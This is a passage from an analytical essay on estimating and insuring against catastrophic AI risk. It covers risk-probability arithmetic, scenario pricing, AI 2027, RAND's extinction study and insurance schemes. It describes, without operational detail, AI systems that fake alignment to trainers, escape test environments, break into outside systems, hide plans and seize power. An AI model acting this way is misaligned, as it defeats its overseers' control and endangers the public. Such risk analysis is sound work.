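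The chess dispute can be read as a disagreement about this chance of success. Believers in the analogy think people looking for a superintelligence's best plan are like beginners looking for Carlsen's best move. Critics think physics, biology and logistics limit the options enough for experts to examine most of them. The search so far has been neither long nor fully public, so its failure to produce an agreed route should not lower anyone's estimate by much. A long search by specialists in weapons, disease and infrastructure would be better evidence. It would also identify the easiest routes, which governments could then make harder.

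### Required steps and alternative routes

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities by telling stories think an outcome is more likely when it follows from a series of likely steps than when it could come about in many unlikely ways, even if the two are equally probable. They gave as examples the success of a plan, which requires every step to work, and the failure of a careful plan, which any one of many unlikely causes could produce.

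Suppose that a catastrophe requires five events, and that each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is

0.5⁵ = 3.1%.

Now suppose that there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%.

Two people could agree that a particular five-step scenario has about a 3% chance of happening, yet disagree almost ninefold about the total risk because one of them also counts nine other independent scenarios that are each about as likely.

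An event's probability should multiply the estimate of total risk only if the catastrophe could not happen without that event. If the catastrophe could still happen another way, the probability applies only to the route that requires the event. For example, an AI that planned to kill people with a virus would need access to a laboratory, but an AI that planned to start a nuclear war would not. Someone who treats laboratory access as a required step for every route will underestimate the total risk.

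Real arguments usually combine the two structures. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the standard argument for extinction-level risk into three premises before criticizing it:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
2. Their goals will probably be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe.
3. Systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans.

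The argument needs all three premises, but the third is true if AI could either destroy humanity rapidly, for example with new technology, or gradually gain more power and resources than people have.

Suppose, only as an illustration, that each of the first two premises has a 50% chance of being true, and that the rapid and gradual routes each have an independent 30% chance of succeeding if they are. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and the total risk is

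0.5 × 0.5 × 0.51 = 13%.

Someone who considered only the rapid route would get 7.5%. Discovering more routes could raise that estimate, but never above 25%, because every route requires the first two premises, and the chance that both are true is 25%.

Objections to a required step are therefore stronger than objections to a particular weapon. Grace doubts, for instance, that useful AI systems must pursue their goals by every available means. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees without trying to control the power company, and some far more capable, commercially valuable systems may be similarly limited. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. A system with only short-term goals would also have less reason to seek power, just as a player in a timed chess game has little reason to stop and raise money for better training.

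Grace also questions whether small errors in an AI's goals would be disastrous. People's values already differ, so an AI whose values differed from a given person's by a similar amount might be no worse for that person than rule by another human. AI systems can learn from examples to produce realistic faces without omitting essential features such as the nose, and they might learn human values about as well. The comparison with faces is less reassuring than the others because a face can be judged by how it looks, while behavior that looks right during training may conceal a different goal. Grace acknowledges that a system might understand what its trainers want and only pretend to have learned it.

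If these objections are correct, the risk is lower for every route that depends on an AI having harmful goals, including routes nobody has imagined. The objections don't apply to routes that begin with a person deliberately using AI to cause harm, so a full estimate would have to treat misuse as a separate branch with its own required steps.

Both calculations can be badly wrong if the events depend on one another, as the stages did in Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump. For example, an AI capable enough to escape its developers' control is probably better than average at hiding and at getting money. If the first of five steps has a 50% chance, but each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 20%, instead of the 3.1% it would be if every step had a 50% chance.

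Dependence between routes usually works in the other direction. Suppose that all ten routes require an AI that wants to harm people, and that there is a 10% chance of such an AI. If it exists, each route has an independent 30% chance of success. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the total risk is

0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 9.7%,

well below the 26% for fully independent routes. In the most extreme case, all ten routes would succeed or fail together and the total would be 3%. If no two could ever succeed in the same world, it would be 30%. Ten routes at 3% each must therefore give a total between 3% and 30%, and a list of routes is not enough to determine where in that range it falls.

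Whether the routes are independent also affects how much a safety measure reduces the risk. When ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, blocking one lowers the total risk from 26.3% to 24.0%. When all ten depend on the same harmful AI, blocking one lowers the total only from 9.72% to 9.60%, because that AI would probably succeed by one of the other nine. Halving the chance that such an AI exists would lower the total to 4.9%. Measures against a single route can still be worthwhile if that route is much easier than the others, or if, like the pandemic defenses in Shulman and Thornley's program, they also protect people from dangers unrelated to AI.

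## Methods for building and pricing catastrophe scenarios

Planners can study a disaster that has never happened by writing a detailed story about it, then asking specialists how likely the disaster is and how much it would cost. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. Other researchers have published AI catastrophe scenarios without estimating their cost. This kind of work can reveal dangers and defenses that nobody had considered, but there is little evidence so far that it makes probability estimates more accurate.

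### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They call the last group *solus Deus scit*, or "God alone knows". An event moves to the second group when someone describes it, and to the first if it happens. In 2026, for example, AI companies disclosed that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments, which people had only imagined before.

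Most risk analysis starts with observed events. Doctors who test a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and how to treat it, so they mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to organize this knowledge into standard terms and reporting systems, and nobody has a comparable catalog of AI catastrophes.

People who rely only on past events may assume that the worst one so far is the worst possible. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. Insurers that planned for nothing worse than the 1993 World Trade Center bombing would have faced losses about 55 times as large in the 2001 attacks.

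### Writing and pricing one story at a time

To move more events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating cycle:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government office, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
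3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into one figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes a new story and starts again.

Each story is a chain of events involving people, AI systems or nature. The most useful ones contain a pivotal decision, where a different choice would have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI model for help making a weapon. If the model's developer had a system for detecting such requests, the developer could alert security agencies, which could then watch the laboratories the terrorist might use.

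The proposal builds on an existing exercise. In 2024, the US terrorism insurance program, a public backstop for private insurers, asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological attack on Atlanta. The scenario gave the time, place and affected area. Each insurer could therefore look up its policies there and estimate the property damage, lost business and medical costs of injured workers, even though nobody has ever carried out such an attack.

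This is a good precedent for estimating losses but not probabilities, because the question about Atlanta does not cover how likely the attack is. The losses are also easier to estimate than those from AI, because an insurer knows which buildings it covers in Atlanta, but nobody has a list of everything a future AI system might be able to damage.

A story that names a street corner and an hour has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. Underwriters have to price the whole class of events it represents, and the price depends on how broad they make that class. If Atlanta were one of 50 equally likely targets for an attack, the chance that the attack hit one of the 50 would be 50 times the chance that it hit Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories because the questions in most prediction markets are vague, but they leave open which details matter for the estimate.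 Pricing only the literal story would make the risk look negligible, but an underwriter who found the details persuasive might overestimate it, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did.

### Adding up the losses

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Disasters arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss over t years is

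X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N,

where N is the number of disasters in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. If λ is the average number of disasters a year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected total is

E[X(t)] = λ × ξ × t.

Suppose an agency has records of costly AI failures at companies, and has written two stories about disasters that have never happened.

| Type of event | Expected number a year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss a year |
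|---|---|---|---|
| Company failure (observed) | 2 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Collapse of a power grid (imagined) | 0.02 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Engineered pandemic (imagined) | 0.001 | $5 trillion | $5 billion |

The expected loss is $8 billion a year, of which $7 billion comes from events that have never happened. If these rates are right, there is an 81% chance that neither imagined disaster will happen in the next ten years. After such a decade, an analyst who counted only past losses would estimate the expected loss at about $1 billion a year.

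An analyst who writes no stories might still think of some of these dangers. If π is the probability of thinking of one, the analyst's estimate falls short on average by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

With π at 25% for both imagined disasters, the shortfall is $5.25 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues prove that the analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. They find that stories help most at the start, when other analysts have thought of few of the dangers, and less if those analysts improve quickly without stories.

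These results compare the analyst's estimates with the underwriters', which may themselves be wrong. If the real chance of the pandemic were 1 in 50,000 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected cost would be $0.1 billion a year instead of $5 billion. The underwriters would overestimate the cost by $4.9 billion, while someone who had never thought of a pandemic would underestimate it by only $0.1 billion. The paper allows for mistakes by the underwriters but assumes that the mistakes average out to zero. It also argues that a biased selection of stories is better than none if it keeps producing new ones, but this holds only if the underwriters price the stories reasonably well.

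### Separate teams and parallel categories

Someone other than the scenario's writer should estimate its probability, mainly because a writer who has spent weeks making a catastrophe convincing is a poor judge of how likely it is. Suppose the writer exaggerates the pandemic's cost tenfold, to $50 trillion. If the underwriters leave its probability at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss rises from $5 billion to $50 billion. If they decide that such an extreme disaster has only a 1 in 20,000 chance a year, the expected loss falls to $2.5 billion.

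In the paper's model, separating the writers from the underwriters corrects for exaggerated stories if the underwriters lower the probability fast enough as the stories become more extreme. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the final figure is exaggerated too, which could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology for no good reason. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance the exaggerated ones.

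The underwriters' skepticism helps only if the story is exaggerated. American insurers were skeptical about terrorism before 2001, and they were wrong. An independent second opinion is still worth having, but the model assumes that it is better than the first, and insurers' experience with house fires or hurricanes gives little reason to expect that for AI.

Carpenter and colleagues also recommend working on several categories of risk at once, because a tenth story about pathogens will probably repeat much of the first nine, while a first story about power grids may reveal a danger missing from the total. In their model, writing more stories about any one category eventually stops being worthwhile. But new categories may keep appearing, so the work as a whole might never end.

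The shortfall formula can help an agency choose which category to study next. Suppose other analysts have a 90% chance of thinking of the pandemic but only a 10% chance of thinking of the grid collapse. A pandemic story then adds an average of $0.5 billion a year to their estimate, while a grid story adds $1.8 billion, even though the pandemic has the larger expected loss. However, the agency would have to guess these numbers before choosing a story, and the exercise is supposed to find them.

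### What the method cannot remove

Writing more scenarios cannot show how much risk remains in the ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have gone through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk. If each new scenario adds less to the total than the one before, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas.

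The model also assumes that disasters arrive independently. In reality, a newly discovered weakness might lead to several attacks in a row, and a power grid failure would damage banks and hospitals. Expected losses still add up correctly when disasters are linked, provided that no two scenarios count the same loss, but assuming independence can underestimate the chance of several disasters at once. In the example above, the chance of a grid collapse and a pandemic in the same year is about 1 in 50,000 if they are independent. If every engineered pandemic also brought down the grid, the chance would be at least 1 in 1,000.

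Carpenter and colleagues accept that some stories should stay private, so that AI systems cannot plan around them. The procedure is also designed to price only sudden harms, not slow ones.

They warn that the simplest way to misuse the method is to treat a horrifying story as sufficient reason for the strictest possible rule. A story also has to include how people would respond to the danger, or the estimated loss will be too high.

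### AI 2027 and its early predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, is a forecast in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and develops superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the other, developers slow down and things go better.

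Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, threw away the first complete version and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They called the task impossible, but thought describing the whole course of events would reveal connections they had missed and let others check their predictions later. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human-level general ability, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

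In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, the best score on a standard programming test rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

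The 65% figure depends partly on judgment, because one of its components is how much AI speeds up software research, which nobody can measure well. In an exchange on the website Second Thoughts, the group said this component scored badly mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025, not because growth since then had been slow.

Other reviewers were also fairly positive. A forum post from April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind. The other 22 were just beginning to come true or were not yet testable. Forecasters at FutureSearch thought the scenario far-fetched when they studied it in 2025, but a year later they found many of its details close to reality.

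*AI 2027* predicted that an AI with exceptional hacking skills would appear in early 2027. According to the tracker, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that level about a year sooner, when it found thousands of unknown software flaws. A planner who used the scenario as a timetable would therefore have prepared for cyberattacks too late. The tracker concludes that risks are arriving before the general abilities that were expected to cause them.

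The group's forecasts changed repeatedly. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that the group had moved its estimates to the early 2030s for AI that can code without human help and to 2034 for superintelligence. By April, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Their medians for automated coding ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

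Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were surprised again three months later, when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that AI itself was responsible for a 1.7-fold speedup, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect AI systems that do research better than the best human teams to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

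This record supports the claim that AI may advance very quickly. It provides little evidence about whether the AI systems would then kill everyone, because the predictions that have come due concern abilities, revenue and computing power, which are the same in both endings until they split. The 2023 study of sceptics and worried forecasters found that people can expect powerful AI and still disagree enormously about the danger.

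### Looking for routes to extinction

In 2025, a team led by Michael Vermeer at RAND, an American policy research organization, tried to test whether AI could cause human extinction. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

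RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025). Disease was harder to dismiss, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to deal with them. The team took climate manipulation most seriously. The Sociable reports that it called this "a true extinction threat" and thought it might disprove the hypothesis.

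Vermeer (2025) explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that each route to human extinction would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plan, and keep running after society collapsed. If every route requires all four, preventing any one of them would block both the routes the team studied and routes nobody has described.

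The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that killing everyone would be easy for an AI that already controlled society. The AI could order some people to kill others, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to the argument about survivors, because they would have little chance against a permanent ruler. But the difficulty then comes earlier, since the AI would first have to gain that much control and keep it. RAND's work is therefore better evidence that a sudden attack would be hard than that extinction is unlikely in the long run.

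Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, respond to people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" They define *omnicide* as the killing of all or almost all humans, classify such events by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each category with a story.

| Who intends to kill | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and use farmland for solar panels, and people starve |
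| States | Automated defenses respond to one another until a border conflict becomes a global war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one releases a disease |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out |
| AI systems | AI systems seize power and later use the remaining humans as raw material |

The categories cover every possible case because one covers killing that nobody intends and the other four cover everyone who could intend it. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, which would help an agency that prices scenarios avoid counting the same disaster twice. But each category could contain any number of routes that nobody has imagined, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities for any of them.

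Their first story conflicts with Vermeer's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident. The machines kill some protesters, but most people die because farming no longer pays and they have no economic or political power left. RAND considered three physical means of killing people and did not study this kind of gradual displacement. Carpenter and colleagues' method might miss it too, because the harm builds up over years and there is no one disaster to price.

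### Whether stories make estimates more accurate

The main advantage of a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* is that people can find out where it was wrong. Its creators could see which trends had moved faster or slower than the scenario, then change their forecasts. The detail did not prevent large surprises, but estimates of the probability of extinction do not get this kind of correction.

Pricing a scenario can also make a guess look more exact than it is. In the earlier example, the total of $8 billion a year includes $5 billion from a pandemic with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the true probability could be ten times lower or ten times higher, the total could be anywhere from $3.5 billion to $53 billion. Asking more underwriters would reduce the effect of individual mistakes but not of shared ones, and they are likely to share many because none of them has seen an AI-assisted pandemic.

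Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether their method is useful is to try it. One fair test would be to have underwriters price stories about AI accidents that cost about $1 billion, since such accidents are probably common enough to check the estimates within a few years. A second group of forecasters could estimate the same losses without reading the stories. If the underwriters did no better than that group, there would be little reason to trust their figures for larger disasters. Better estimates would support the method for accidents of that size, though it would remain uncertain whether the skill carried over to events nobody had seen.

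Some benefits of catastrophe scenarios do not depend on accurate probabilities. A hospital can learn from a scenario about a long power cut that its backup generators would run out of fuel. It can then buy more fuel without knowing the annual chance of an AI attack on the grid. If the same weakness appears in scenarios about storms, equipment failures and ordinary sabotage, the hospital has even less need for a precise estimate of the risk from AI.

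## What commercial and public insurance can cover

An underwriter can price an AI catastrophe without being willing to insure against it. In 2026, specialist insurers cover AI failures up to about $50 million per customer. Schemes like the one for nuclear accidents could cover tens of billions of dollars, and governments could promise to pay more. Such schemes would help the victims of a recoverable catastrophe, and some might make developers more careful.

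### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge new risks by criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* condenses to six. Losses should be random and independent of one another, and insurers should be able to assess their probability and size. The largest possible loss should be limited, and the premium should be acceptable to both buyer and insurer. Buyers should not cause losses on purpose or take less care once insured (moral hazard).

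Randomness, the requirement that a loss be accidental for the policyholder, is the easiest condition for an AI catastrophe to meet. If a system escaped during testing and damaged a power grid, the damage would be an accident for its developer, just as a house fire is for a homeowner. A company might also be able to insure itself against lawsuits over a terrorist attack that its model assisted, even though the terrorists could not insure an attack they were planning.

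Assessing the losses is much harder. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in 2026, lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. Insurers have no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and claims for other AI losses go out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

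Losses are also unlikely to be independent, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One flaw could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes this dependence on a few models as the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

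An AI catastrophe has no obvious maximum loss. An insurer can protect itself by capping what a policy pays, but somebody else still bears any damage above the cap.

Moral hazard is hard to control because insurers rarely know how their customers use AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported mature controls for autonomous agents.

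Insurance against catastrophic AI risks would be expensive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the usual annual premium for cyber insurance at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy's maximum payout. For catastrophic AI risks, conversations with insurers suggested 6% to 10%. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which a leading developer could afford.

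A risk that fails some of these tests can still become insurable. Insurers refused to cover the first nuclear power plants, but learned to assess the risks after the government pushed insurers into the market. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with known dangers even when the probability is uncertain, but do badly with dangers they have not thought of, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures during Covid.

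### What insurers cover in 2026

Most large insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their standard policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to do so, and that regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. However, insurers may not use the exclusions they have permission for, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own.

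CSIS also reproduces a table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, the insurance covers the risk in 13, offers limited cover in 9 and excludes the risk in 90. Businesses can still insure against some losses, including injuries and property damage caused by faulty AI.

A small specialist market covers AI explicitly. The reinsurer Munich Re pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover for errors and false statements by AI, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million by October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright case.

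Insurers may also be covering AI losses unintentionally. If a policy doesn't mention AI, a court may decide that it covers AI losses. Insurers call this silent cover, and CSIS cites an estimate that it accounts for more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether an ordinary cyber policy covers such a break-in could depend on whether its definition of a "user" includes an AI agent.

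Silent cover can leave buyers without protection they expected, just as it can leave insurers with claims they didn't expect. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Lloyd's dealt with a similar problem in cyber insurance from 2019 by making insurers state whether each policy covered cyber losses. Some insurers responded by adding exclusions, but buyers could at least see which losses weren't covered.

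Two scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think the worries about AI insurance will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that insurance policies already cover some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. That growth seems likely for insurance against everyday AI errors, though the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. The comparison with cyber is less reassuring for catastrophes, because most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude the largest attacks.

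### A $10 billion company and a $1 trillion disaster

Even if insurers offered unlimited cover, a developer would not want to buy enough. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. The other 99% of the expected harm falls on people the bankrupt company could not compensate.

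Suppose extra testing would cost $50 million a year and halve the risk. The testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $5 million, so a company that cared only about profit would refuse to do it. It would also refuse to buy insurance coverage above $10 billion, because the premium would protect only other people.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. In theory, limited assets can also encourage care, because victims can no longer claim the money a company has spent on safety, but this incentive is weak for rare disasters. In the example, spending $50 million on testing would lower the company's expected payments to victims by at most another $50,000.

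A richer developer has more to lose, and one with $1 trillion in assets would face the whole loss in the example, though its shares would probably be worth far less after its system caused such a disaster. Developers also pass losses to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business to the fees that business paid in the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims.

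Competition adds another reason to spend too little on safety. Suppose ten such companies face the same risk, and a $30 million research project would halve it for all of them. Each would save $5 million, so none would pay for the project alone, although together they would save $50 million. The public would avoid $5 billion of expected harm. The research is a public good, because everyone can use it at once and it is hard to charge them for it.

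The Australian Treasury lecture calls the survival of humanity a global public good because every country benefits when one of them lowers the risk. If the United States pays to lower it, only about 4% of the people it protects are American, and other governments may prefer to wait for it to act. Future generations would benefit too, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. By contrast, a company that makes its models more capable keeps much of the profit.

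### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy insurance. If an accident happened, the insurer would pay victims what the developer owed them, up to the policy's limit. The premium would also make the developer pay in advance for a risk it now ignores. If the company in the example had to buy a $1 trillion policy at a premium equal to the expected loss, it would pay $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save it $500 million a year, so it would be willing to spend $50 million on testing.

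No insurer could sell that policy. Trout expects the market to fail well before coverage reaches $1 billion, but recommends requiring at least $2 billion. In the example, a $2 billion policy would raise the money available to victims from $10 billion to $12 billion, or 1.2% of the damage.

Trout's case for compulsory cover therefore depends less on compensation than on what insurers would do to prevent accidents. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Trout, who works for AIUC, finds that this is most likely under the following conditions:

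- Without insurance, companies would take too little care, because of limited assets, competition or overconfidence.
- A few large customers hold large policies, so that a close inspection of each is worth the cost. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.
- The insurer specializes in one industry, or its customers own it.
- One insurer dominates the market. Otherwise, competitors can benefit from its safety research without paying for it.
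- The law makes clear who must pay, preferably without requiring victims to prove carelessness. Otherwise, insurers may find it cheaper to help customers avoid blame than to help them avoid accidents.

American Nuclear Insurers meets most of these conditions. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Studies of pollution insurance also fit the pattern. Cover for frequent small leaks sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

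Cyber insurance is the main warning that insuring AI might not make it safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. Some insurers also helped clients hire lawyers who kept damaging information confidential.

A law that required many businesses to hold modest policies for all kinds of AI harm would probably repeat what happened with cyber insurance. Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophes, and would stop insurers from excluding those catastrophes. Trout would also ban "captives", insurers that a developer owns and uses to insure itself, because they would have little reason to challenge their owner.

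Even a well-designed requirement leaves the insurer, like the developer, with a limit on what it can lose. An insurer with $2 billion at stake loses the same amount whether the damage is $20 billion or $1 trillion. Trout thinks this matters little, because companies would take much the same precautions against any potential damage above a certain level. That is plausible for secure testing, which helps prevent accidents of every size, but less so for expensive emergency measures whose main use is to stop a large disaster from becoming much larger.

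### Industry mutuals

If commercial insurers won't provide enough cover, AI developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members pay premiums into a common fund, which compensates the victims of any member's accident and returns any surplus to the members. Nuclear operators have a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

A mutual could also solve part of the public-good problem. The ten companies in the example could each contribute $3 million to the $30 million project and save $5 million. Members know the technology better than an outside insurer, and each has a reason to object if another takes risks with the common fund. Trout suggests that if developers refused to form a mutual, governments could require commercial insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

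The mutual's members could still run out of money. Even if all ten companies gave up everything they owned, they could pay only $100 billion, a tenth of the damage. A catastrophe that frightened customers away from AI would also weaken every member just when the mutual needed their money. Members might also be tempted to set premiums too low, so Trout wants any approved insurer to have a high rating for financial strength.

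### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers, and they already cover some hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happened, the money would go toward the damage; otherwise, investors would eventually get it back.

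Reti and Weil estimate the yearly return by adding the expected loss to a multiple of it, which rewards investors for the uncertainty. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6:

2% + 4 × 2% = 10%, or 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil, one of whom runs a company that measures AI risk, think cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would be 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

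The contract would have to define the disaster precisely. Paying after a court ruling would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but people could dispute whether the AI was in control. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids disputes over blame but weakens each company's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil would partly correct for this by charging more to developers with worse safety ratings.

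They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the risk, or because the bonds would lose money just as their technology shares collapsed. Trout and colleagues add that investors couldn't set a sensible price until someone had assessed each developer, which would be expensive.

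### Strict liability and near misses

All these schemes depend on the law making developers pay for the harm they cause. In most accident cases, victims must prove that a company was careless, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what careful AI development looks like. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. This gives it more reason to invest in safety and less to rely on legal maneuvering, but does not increase how much it can pay, so the company in the example would still pay at most $10 billion.

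One addition is residual liability, under which the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt company cannot. Developers would then have a financial reason to watch one another, as they would in a mutual insurer. Careful companies might reasonably object to paying for a reckless rival they had no power to stop.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the bond proposal, also favors larger punitive damages when a company narrowly avoids a catastrophe. Suppose the company in the example has a 10% chance of a dangerous incident each year, and 1 in 100 such incidents becomes the $1 trillion disaster. If courts charged $10 billion for each near miss, the company would expect to pay about $1 billion a year, which equals the expected harm. This would make it as careful as if it had unlimited assets. But the company owns only $10 billion, so if near misses were rarer, it couldn't pay the required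 penalty. The method also fails if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

### Governments as insurers of last resort

Governments can raise more money than any company, through taxes and borrowing. The United States has used this power to cover nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provides three layers of cover. Private insurance pays about the first $500 million. Reactor operators then pay up to about $13 billion, collected after an accident, and the government is responsible for losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues credit the system with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and say it has earned the government a modest profit.

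After September 11, 2001, insurers added exclusions for terrorism, and some airlines and construction projects could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and building work stopped. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 created a program in which the federal government shares catastrophic losses with insurers once the Treasury secretary has certified an attack. Insurers then returned to the market. Trout and colleagues call the program a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

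A proposal described by CSIS would apply the layered structure of nuclear insurance to AI, with about $500 million from private insurers and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, a $1 trillion disaster would leave the government with $979.5 billion, or 98% of the cost. Taxpayers would provide nearly all of the cover, so it matters a great deal whether developers pay for it.

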